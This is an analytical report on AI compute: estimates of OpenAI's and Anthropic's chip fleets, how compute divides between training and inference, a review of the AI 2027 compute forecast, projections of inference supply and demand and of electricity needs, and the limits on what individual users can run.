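*AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from the power capacity it added each year. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that each year's added capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs and converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e).

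A chip's power here includes its share of the server and other computing equipment around it. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts with its server, and a further 14% for equipment such as networking brings that to about 1,450. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e of the older chip or 1,210 H100e of the newer one. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimated mix was about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the GB200's, which averages about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives

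1,900 × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e.

The full model, which also includes older A100 chips and allows for errors in each input, has a median of 1.74 million.

The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's stated gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only the equipment. If they cover the whole building, the equipment got less power and OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e.

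Spending provides a partial check on the estimate of OpenAI's capacity from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its estimated rate of spending at the end of the year by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. If the spending figures are right for both years, OpenAI's capacity grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 instead of 4.5-fold. Its growth rate is therefore less certain than its capacity at the end of 2025.

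The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis. It starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or an error in the memo could explain the gap. Physical evidence supports a large fleet, though. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

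The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in whether they include inference run by cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may equal up to 25% of the compute in OpenAI's whole fleet. Anthropic's estimate includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them. Comparing the two fleets therefore probably understates how much hardware serves OpenAI's models.

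### The share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how many of the chips sold were already operating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were operating and the five developers' share was 38%. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were operating and the share was 51%. In its May article, published before the newer fleet estimates, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half.

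OpenAI had about 11% of operating capacity with the shorter delay and 15% with the longer one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 20% to 30%. The rest of the world's chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific software and the systems that choose what people see on social networks. Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100e, but it says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and business use of Gemini.

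A forecast cannot count all AI chips as available for reasoning models, because a large share do other work. That share could shrink if companies will pay more for agents than for other uses, since providers can then rent more of the same chips to the developers of reasoning models. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets did grow faster than the world total.

### The case for an equal split

An estimate of the fleet's size does not show how much of the fleet serves customers. One theory predicts the split from the possibility of substituting training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with the coincidence that a training run took about as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models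 of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a training run took about as much compute as inference on 30 trillion tokens.

The proposed explanation is that developers can reach the same quality with more training and less inference, or the reverse, and will look for the cheapest combination. Let T be the compute for training a model and I the compute for all the inference it does over its lifetime. Suppose that performance depends on

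a·log T + b·log I,

where a and b measure how much a proportional increase in each one helps. The developer wants to minimise T + I while holding this performance fixed.

Raising training compute by 1% improves performance in proportion to a and costs 0.01T. Raising inference by 1% improves it in proportion to b and costs 0.01I. If one of the two gives more improvement per FLOP, the developer can save compute by shifting towards it. At the cheapest combination, neither does:

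a/T = b/I, so T/I = a/b.

The result does not depend on the number of answers. If the model gives N answers that each use i FLOP, then I = N × i, and a larger N changes log I by a constant without affecting a or b. A developer that gains customers should therefore increase both training and total inference and keep their ratio the same. With a = b, ten times as many answers of the same quality would require only about 3.2 times as much training compute and 3.2 times as much total inference compute, because the extra training reduces the inference each answer needs.

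When a equals b, ten times more training compute makes up for ten times less inference compute, and a developer should split compute equally between the two. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. Raising training to 10 and cutting inference to 10 keeps quality the same and reduces total compute from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

Suppose that increasing training compute by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) lets a developer cut inference compute by an order of magnitude with no change in performance. Then 0.5a = b, so a/b = 2 and training should receive two-thirds of the compute. A developer that started with 150 zettaFLOP for each could raise training to 189 and cut inference to 95, lowering the total from 300 to about 283.

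The saving in that example is under 6%. Costs change little near the best split, so a developer has little reason to find it exactly. With a = b, spending twice as much on one side as on the other costs 6% more than an equal split, and spending ten times as much costs 74% more. The theory can therefore predict that neither side will exceed the other tenfold, but not that a company's accounts will show 50% rather than 65%.

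The values of a and b mostly predate reasoning models. Epoch AI relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far several techniques can shift compute between training and inference. Training a smaller model on more text can reduce inference compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude in exchange for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute, which implies a training share of 37%. Generating many answers and checking them with little compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute with six of inference compute, which implies a training share of 67%. The review has no numbers for chain of thought.

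Newer evidence partly fills that gap. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of science scores, ten times more training reduced the inference needed by a factor of about 14, which implies a training share of 54%. In Ord's reading of o1's chart, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gave about half as much improvement as a tenfold increase in inference. By the same formula, the best amount of reinforcement learning would be half of lifetime inference. Both estimates are rough and apply to one kind of test, but neither is near the tenfold difference between a and b that would make training or inference dominate.

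### The recorded split between research and serving

According to Epoch AI, more of OpenAI's reported compute spending went to research and development than to inference in 2024, and the two were roughly even in 2025. Epoch AI's other figures put the research and development share for 2024 at roughly 74%, or about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion in reported cloud spending.

Anthropic's spending starts closer to an even split and shifts in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending cites press reports from before Anthropic's share offering that it spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports a slightly higher total from the prospectus, $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure.

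*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026 using the same prospectus. The prospectus does not directly give the shares of compute, so the limits below are the outlet's estimates or are derived from them.

| Use of compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
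| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold between the two periods, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Using revenue as a stand-in for inference compute would therefore have overestimated the increase about sixfold. Higher prices per unit of compute and better efficiency presumably explain part of the difference.

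Demand for inference can be high despite the low share of compute used for serving. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. When chips are scarce, the share depends on how the company rations them. A developer that expects a better model to bring in more money later may give chips to research while paying customers wait.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports Anthropic's updated total of $18.8 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for January to September 2026. This implies almost $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. About $5 billion of the third-quarter costs went to short-term capacity, which Anthropic says is significantly more expensive than capacity under its long contracts, so its computing capacity probably grew by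 less than its spending.

As a very rough estimate, half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and 40% of Anthropic's 1.19 million went to serving customers at the end of 2025, a total of about 1.35 million H100e, or 8% to 11% of the world's operating capacity. This estimate applies shares of a year's spending to chip counts on a single date, and it leaves out Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models. Even so, the two companies themselves appear to have used only a small part of the world's AI chips to serve customers.

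### Why the split is a weak test of the theory

The T in the derivation is the compute that trains one model, but a company's research and development budget covers much more, so OpenAI's even split in 2025 supports the prediction less than it appears to. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one video model, whose training compute is uncertain.

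If T counts only final training runs, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on training in 2024 and, by subtraction, about $1.8 billion on inference, which is almost four times as much. If T counts the whole research budget, training was instead almost three times as large as inference. Both ratios are within a factor of ten, so both fit the loose version of the theory. Neither definition of T is clearly right, because experiments improve the final model but also help with later ones.

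Research budgets also include a lot of inference, such as generating trial answers in reinforcement learning and running finished models to write training data or help staff. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because it involves inference. If inference took a third of the research budget, a company that reported an even split between research and serving would be using two-thirds of its compute to run models. Longer chains of thought make inference for research use more compute too, so they could increase spending on both research and serving without changing the recorded split.

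The accounts also cover a calendar year, while the theory concerns a model's lifetime. Suppose a company trains a model in one year and serves it the next, using equal compute for each, and quadruples its training compute every year. Each year it uses one unit of compute to serve the old model and four to train the new one, so its accounts show 80% for training. OpenAI's 74% in 2024 would be close to what the equal-split theory predicts for a company growing at that rate, and the even split in 2025 would suggest that inference had overtaken training over a model's lifetime. Real companies release models within months and serve several at once, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

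Epoch AI also notes that its derivation assumes developers know in advance how much people will use a model, which they do not. Developers may misjudge demand or run out of ways to substitute training for inference.

A better test would divide a single model's FLOP into pre-training, trial answers, parameter updates and serving customers until the developer withdrew it. In March 2026, Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data. Anthropic has since reported the cost of serving its customers in its prospectus, but it runs all its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them among training, research and serving.

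## Forecasts of inference demand and of the compute to meet it

Company records cover only past computing, so forecasters have to start from something else they can count to estimate how much inference people will want and whether there will be enough chips for it. Romeo Dean started from chip factories and estimated what one company could run in 2027. Epoch AI compared the tokens that existing chips could produce with the tokens people seemed to want. In a separate estimate, it started from labour and worked out how many tokens an AI uses to do a day of human work.

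### From chip factories to one company's fleet

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its computing figures. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The yearly growth rate has two parts:

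1.35 (more computing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (more chip area) ≈ 2.2,

which he gives as 2.25.

Dean's figure of 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production depends on two manufacturing steps: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory AI chips need. Capacity for each had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean expected it to double every year after that, but thought that harder manufacturing would reduce that growth by a factor of 1.2. Silicon wafers seemed less of a problem, since AI chips had used at most 3% of the output of the two relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. Dean thought wafers would become the limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

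He also expected the leading AI company's share of the stock to rise from 5–10% to 15–20%. Its computing power would then grow about 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's. For illustration, he assumed that the leader would be OpenAI, and he divided its compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
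| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average fleet, H100e | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million |

The share for serving customers falls from 33% to 13% because, in the scenario, the company delays the release of its best models and uses them for its own research. But the fleet grows 60-fold, so the number of chips serving customers still rises from about 80,000 H100e to about 2 million. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because a larger number would not have enough chips for their experiments.

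Besides serving customers, the company in this table uses inference to generate training data, do research and monitor other models. With those uses included, inference falls from 56% of compute in 2024 to 45% at the end of 2027, a much smaller drop than in serving alone. These figures exclude the trial answers that models write during reinforcement learning, which Dean counts as training.

Dean considers his figures for chip production and company shares informed but uncertain forecasts. He describes the division among uses as a best guess.

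### How memory bandwidth becomes copies and speed

To estimate how many AI researchers could run on 6% of the fleet, Dean switched from measuring capacity in H100e to measuring memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. He assumed that by 2027 the company would have its own inference chip with the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s (720 TB per second) and 17.8 TB of memory.

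Suppose the company has 1,000 of these chips and loads a model with 10 trillion parameters onto each. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 5 TB, and Dean leaves 11 TB for KV caches. An AI researcher with 20,000 tokens of context needs a cache of

20,000 tokens × 250 layers × 50,000 numbers × 2 (keys and values) × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 GB.

The factor of 0.1 represents grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Each chip has room for 440 such caches, so the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 researchers. A chip has to read all 16 TB of parameters and caches to generate one token for each of its 440 researchers. Each researcher therefore gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

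The company could instead spread the model across groups of ten chips and run only ten researchers on each group. Each group reads about 5.3 TB per step at a combined 7,200 TB per second, so each researcher gets about 1,350 tokens per second, 30 times as many as before. But the company can now run only 1,000 researchers, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because the chips reload the parameters for so few users. Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay, which is optimistic given Erdil's finding that such delays limit the speed of a single response.

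Dean expects the company to choose something between these extremes. In his table for the last quarter of 2027, the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second on about 10,000 of the chips, after better algorithms have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters. But his summary gives about 1 million copies at 500 words per second, or 50 times human thinking speed. A word is longer than an average token, so the summary has both more copies and faster ones, and a trade-off between copies and speed cannot explain the difference. The table is the better guide because Dean lists the chips and model sizes behind it.

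### The forecast against later data

Enough time has passed to compare Dean's figures for 2025 and, more tentatively, 2026 with what happened.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 52 million sold, 32–41 million operating |
| Leader's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
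| Leader's average fleet, 2026 | 4 million H100e | About 4.4 million (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |

The estimates for 2026 are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become 52 million by the end of 2026. Subtracting chips that buyers have not yet installed would leave 32 to 41 million. Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth for OpenAI in 2026, which would take its fleet from 1.74 million H100e to about 7 million, with an average of about 4.4 million over the year.

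The chip forecast has held up well so far. Spending has been higher than Dean expected, although two of his tables give different figures for each year. If OpenAI has roughly the predicted number of chips but pays more for them, computing power costs more than he assumed.

Dean's split of compute among uses matches less well. He put serving at 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025, whereas OpenAI spent about equally on research and inference. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are closer to his 28% for that year, with at most 34% going to paying and free users combined.

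In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project also judged compute growth to be mostly on pace. The largest training run was a possible exception, because the group's best guess was that no leading company had yet done one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The group estimated that progress across all its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, and allowing for slower expected growth in training compute and staff, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of in 2027. Dean's projected fall in serving to 13% depends on that transition, so it is a forecast for 2027 only under the scenario's assumptions.

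### When demand would overtake supply

Dean's method estimates how many chips a company might give to inference, but it does not test whether customers want more than those chips can supply. Epoch AI compared supply with demand in May 2026 by supposing that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6. Together, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, or 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

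For demand, it used the range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second that it had obtained by extending heavy use at Meta and Apple to software engineers worldwide. It estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold. The time until demand catches up is

years = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4).

With 20 billion tokens of supply and 4 billion of demand, this gives log(5) ÷ log(2.94), or about 1.5 years. The other combinations are:

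| Input length | Supply, tokens per second | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already eight times supply |

The years are counted from about spring 2026. The supply figures cover chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips take three to six months to install, so the supply figures roughly match the date of the demand figures.

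The middle row fits programming agents best, but its five-month figure assumes the high demand estimate, which is closer to a ceiling than to current use. The low estimate understates demand because it covers only engineers, and other people use AI too.

A twofold error in supply or demand moves the crossing by about eight months. Epoch AI counted chips that provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest were equally good at inference, supply would be 2.5 times as large and the crossing would come about ten months later. But Epoch AI also assumed that all the chips it counted were serving tokens. If half of them do research, training or other work, the crossing comes eight months earlier, which nearly cancels out the first correction.

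The growth rates matter more. Google's total traffic grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and if demand grew at that rate, the 1.5-year gap would become 2.4 years. Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. Epoch AI later found that capacity for agentic inference had also grown about 4.6-fold in a year. If demand and capacity both kept growing at that rate, demand would never catch up.

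However, Google's traffic understates demand when chips are short, because traffic can then grow no faster than capacity, even if customers want much more. The later match between the two growth rates is therefore consistent with either a balanced market or one where a chip shortage is already limiting traffic.

### Fixed model size and fixed price

The comparison is meant to hold model size and token price constant. The supply calculation does this because every token comes from Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the demand figures do not, since they mix models of all sizes and cover a period when prices changed.

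If total token use grows tenfold a year but the average token takes half as much compute each year because users move to smaller models, demand measured in Kimi-sized tokens grows only fivefold a year. At that rate, demand starting at 4 billion would take 4.2 years, instead of 1.5, to catch up with supply starting at 20 billion.

Falling prices have a similar effect. When tokens get cheaper, people buy more, so part of the tenfold growth would not have happened at the old price. Zhu found that the average list price at constant quality fell about 1.7-fold a year. If halving the price doubles the number of tokens people buy, growth at a constant price would be about 10 ÷ 1.7, or 5.9-fold, and the crossing would take 2.9 years. The market may respond to price more or less strongly than this assumes.

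Other changes would bring a shortage closer. Smaller models may soon become good enough for jobs that nobody gives to AI today, which would add demand. Supply would fall by 70% if the typical request grew from 8,000 to 25,000 input tokens.

Longer reasoning would also raise demand, but Epoch AI's calculation assumes 1,000 output tokens for all three types of request. By the same formulas, adding an 8,000-token chain of thought to a request with 8,000 input tokens would reduce the number of requests a rack can finish per second by a factor of roughly four to ten, depending on how many users share the rack. Total output in tokens per second would change much less, so a forecast of token supply could look adequate even as the number of questions the chips can answer falls sharply.

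If demand outgrew the available compute, prices for large models would rise until some buyers used less or switched to smaller ones. Epoch AI expects large models to be used increasingly for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users rely on small models that keep improving. It sees Anthropic's lower quotas at peak hours as an early sign of pressure on compute.

### Counting AI labour in workdays

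Token counts are hard to relate to economic activity, so in October 2025 Epoch AI converted OpenAI's inference capacity into "digital workers". The formula is

digital workers = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per human workday.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many tokens GPT-5 generates a day. The first was based on compute. Epoch thought OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. If GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, it could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate, based on usage, was similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and a quarter as many tokens again for API customers, GPT-5 would generate about 20 trillion tokens a day. The combined median was 19 trillion.

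Converting a workday into tokens is much less certain. One approach assumes a worker thinks at 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal one workday for nearly 80 million workers.

The other approach uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which corresponds to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

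The median counts only work of the kinds that GPT-5 can do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative. An older method, which divides the available compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures differ by a factor of about 70.

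The thinking-speed approach can overcount workers when models reason at greater length. If a model starts writing twice as many tokens to answer the same questions, OpenAI generates twice as many tokens per day, and dividing by a fixed 240,000 tokens per workday gives twice as many workers for the same work. The METR approach avoids this because the tokens needed per task would double too. It is the better basis for a forecast, as long as someone updates the task measurements for each new model.

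Token demand also depends on task length. AISI's fitted trend implies that an eight-hour task takes about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so multiplying the one-hour figure by eight may overstate what the longer task needs. But failed attempts increase the tokens needed per success, just as they increase the cost.

A count of digital workers also means little without a definition of a worker. Dean's 600,000 copies, at 430 tokens per second each, would generate about 22 trillion tokens a day. This is close to the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 and converted to 7 million workers. Dean counts copies that run nonstop and many times faster than a person thinks, while Epoch AI counts eight-hour days of work. His copies would also run a much larger model, so the similar token totals don't imply equally capable workers.

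### From workdays to electricity

A forecaster can run the same calculation in the other direction, by assuming how much work AI will do and then estimating the electricity it would need:

electricity = workdays × tokens per workday × energy per token.

The rack in Epoch AI's engineering calculation needs about 150 kilowatts for its 72 chips and their servers. If it produces 120,000 output tokens per second with 25,000-token inputs, each output token takes roughly 1.25 joules, including the energy for reading the input. With 128,000-token inputs and 10,000 output tokens per second, each takes roughly 15 joules.

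The table shows the average power these figures imply for AI to do as much work as one billion people, each working 250 days a year. It gives results for the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range from METR's tasks.

| Output tokens per workday | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 8 GW | 95 GW |
| 8 million | 80 GW | 950 GW |

According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, the world had about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. A billion digital workers could need anywhere from about a quarter of that capacity to over 30 times that capacity. Tokens per workday and context length each change the estimate by a factor of ten or more, far more than the price of electricity or the number of working days does.

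All four figures assume fully loaded racks, a model of Kimi K2.6's size and 2025 chips, and exclude cooling. They also count every token in METR's tasks as output. Much of what agents process is probably cached input, so the right-hand column in particular may be too high.

Prices offer a rough cross-check. Suppose that a workday takes 10 million tokens, mostly cached input, at an average price of $1 per million. If 60% of that $10 covers the cost of running the service, and a tenth of that cost is electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, each workday takes 10 kilowatt-hours. A billion workers would then need about 285 GW averaged over a year, which is within the range in the table. These inputs are only illustrative, and the calculation has the same weak point, since doubling the tokens per workday doubles the electricity.

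Better measurements of completed work would narrow the range more than better forecasts of chip production. These measurements would need to count all the tokens an agent used, including those used in failed attempts, separate new output from cached input, and cover jobs other than programming.

### Growth in training and inference together

These calculations don't show how much compute developers will leave for inference as training also grows. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that leading developers will multiply their compute for both training and inference by about four to five each year. Training compute for notable models has grown at that rate since 2010. If that growth continues, training the largest model of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest model at the time of the report.

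The report forecasts that training and inference compute will grow together, partly because developers can substitute one for the other, as in the argument for an equal split. It also forecasts that any one model's lifetime inference compute will be comparable to its training compute.

It also estimates, from reported spending and energy use, that inference had received 60% to 80% of compute at large developers. That looks inconsistent with Anthropic's accounts, but the companies and dates differ, and the definitions may too. For example, inference's share in Dean's table for 2024 is 33% if only serving is counted and 56% if all the listed inference is counted.

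The supply of chips is a more serious difficulty. The report projects that the world's installed computing power will grow only 2.3-fold a year. A single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the installed total, according to the report, so individual runs have room to grow faster than that total, but a developer's whole fleet has less room to do so.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute capacity at the end of 2025. If their combined compute grew 4.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.3-fold, they would need all of the world's compute in about two and a half to three years. World growth of 2.6-fold a year would delay that by only a few months. So the two companies cannot both keep growing at the predicted rate until 2030 unless chip production speeds up considerably.

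In Epoch AI's slower illustration, the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's compute triples. Starting from a 20% share, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on the whole industry's growth. To keep quadrupling, companies would have to more than double their investment every year from a level that may already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

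### Limits on chips, memory and power

Forecasters disagree about how quickly supply can grow beyond 2027. In Epoch AI's supply-and-demand comparison, inference capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year until 2032. Europe 2031, which built on Dean's work, expects growth in AI data-centre power to slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, and says the AI Futures Project earlier forecast 435 GW by 2030.

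Going from 30 GW to 370 GW in five years requires growth of about 1.65-fold a year. Dean uses a trend of chips doing about 1.26 times as much computing per watt each year, so total computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year. That is about 40-fold over five years, compared with more than 450-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth per watt could improve faster than arithmetic per watt, which would narrow the gap for inference, but it is still risky to assume 3.4-fold annual growth beyond the next year or two.

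Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very complex machines to print the finest features on chips. It assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could in theory produce chips needing 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. But many of the machines make other kinds of chips, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory or packaging could limit AI chip production even when wafers are available. If half the EUV capacity went to AI, the total would be 390 to 430 GW, only slightly more than the forecast.

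Enverus, an energy-analytics company, is more pessimistic. It projects annual AI chip production of 25 GW in 2030 (range 18 to 35 GW) and names advanced packaging as the main short-term bottleneck. Reaching 370 GW in five years would require adding an average of 68 GW a year. The difference may be partly because Enverus counts only the power of the chips themselves, while Europe 2031 counts whole data centres. The Enverus figure comes from a press release that gives little detail about the method.

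Power forecasts have been less accurate than chip forecasts. Dean's forecast of the chip stock was close, but he expected AI data centres to need about 15 GW in 2025, half of Europe 2031's estimate for the start of 2026. He assumed each H100e would use 750 watts by then, including cooling, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's fleet works out to about 1,060 watts each before cooling. However, his projection for the leading company, about 10 GW by the end of 2027, is near OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts during that year.

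### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones come out, so the rise suggests that buyers were competing for limited capacity.

Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the full payment by Colossus 1's chips alone gives $5.70 per H100e-hour. The true rate is lower because the price also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

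Developers' compute budgets have grown faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep increasing their spending at these rates, the two companies must buy chips that would otherwise go to other users or pay more for each one.

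Chipmakers have increased production in response, although expanding it takes time. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, which accounted for most of the increase, and the rest came from a shift to more powerful TPU models. Epoch AI reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

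These signs are better evidence for the predicted shortage than token traffic is, because prices can rise even when traffic has no room to grow. But they don't show that customers' inference caused the shortage. Most of Anthropic's computing budget went to training, research and internal use, so much of the competition for chips probably comes from developers' own work.

Some of that work is itself inference. In October, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. A year at that rate would multiply their use by about 4,000, so the growth cannot last long. The share of OpenAI's compute that this use started from is unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether the company is near the 4% that Dean assigned to AI research assistants in 2026.

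## Estimates of what malicious and ordinary users can run

Even if the world has plenty of chips, a single user may be able to run very little. A student, a small company and a criminal all face three limits: how much money they have, how fast their hardware generates tokens, and how much a provider allows them to do. The tightest limit determines how many tasks they can finish:

tasks = the smallest of (budget ÷ cost per task), (tokens the hardware can generate ÷ tokens per task) and (tokens the provider allows ÷ tokens per task).

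Available compute therefore means budget, hardware and permitted access together. A longer chain of thought lowers all three numbers.

### Four ways to get compute

People who own the hardware can run a model without anyone's permission. A top gaming card costs under $2,500, according to Epoch AI, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000. Large models need many chips. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 GB and an H100 holds 80 GB, so storing them takes at least seven H100s, which cost about $280,000 before servers and electricity.

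Renting chips avoids the large upfront payment. At the $2 per H100-hour that Erdil assumed in 2025, $10,000 would rent seven H100s for about 30 days. But a renter who sends one request at a time gets none of the savings from batching.

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on a company's chips and handles many customers' requests together. This is usually cheaper, but the company controls access. As Zhang notes, it can monitor usage, update its filters and cut customers off.

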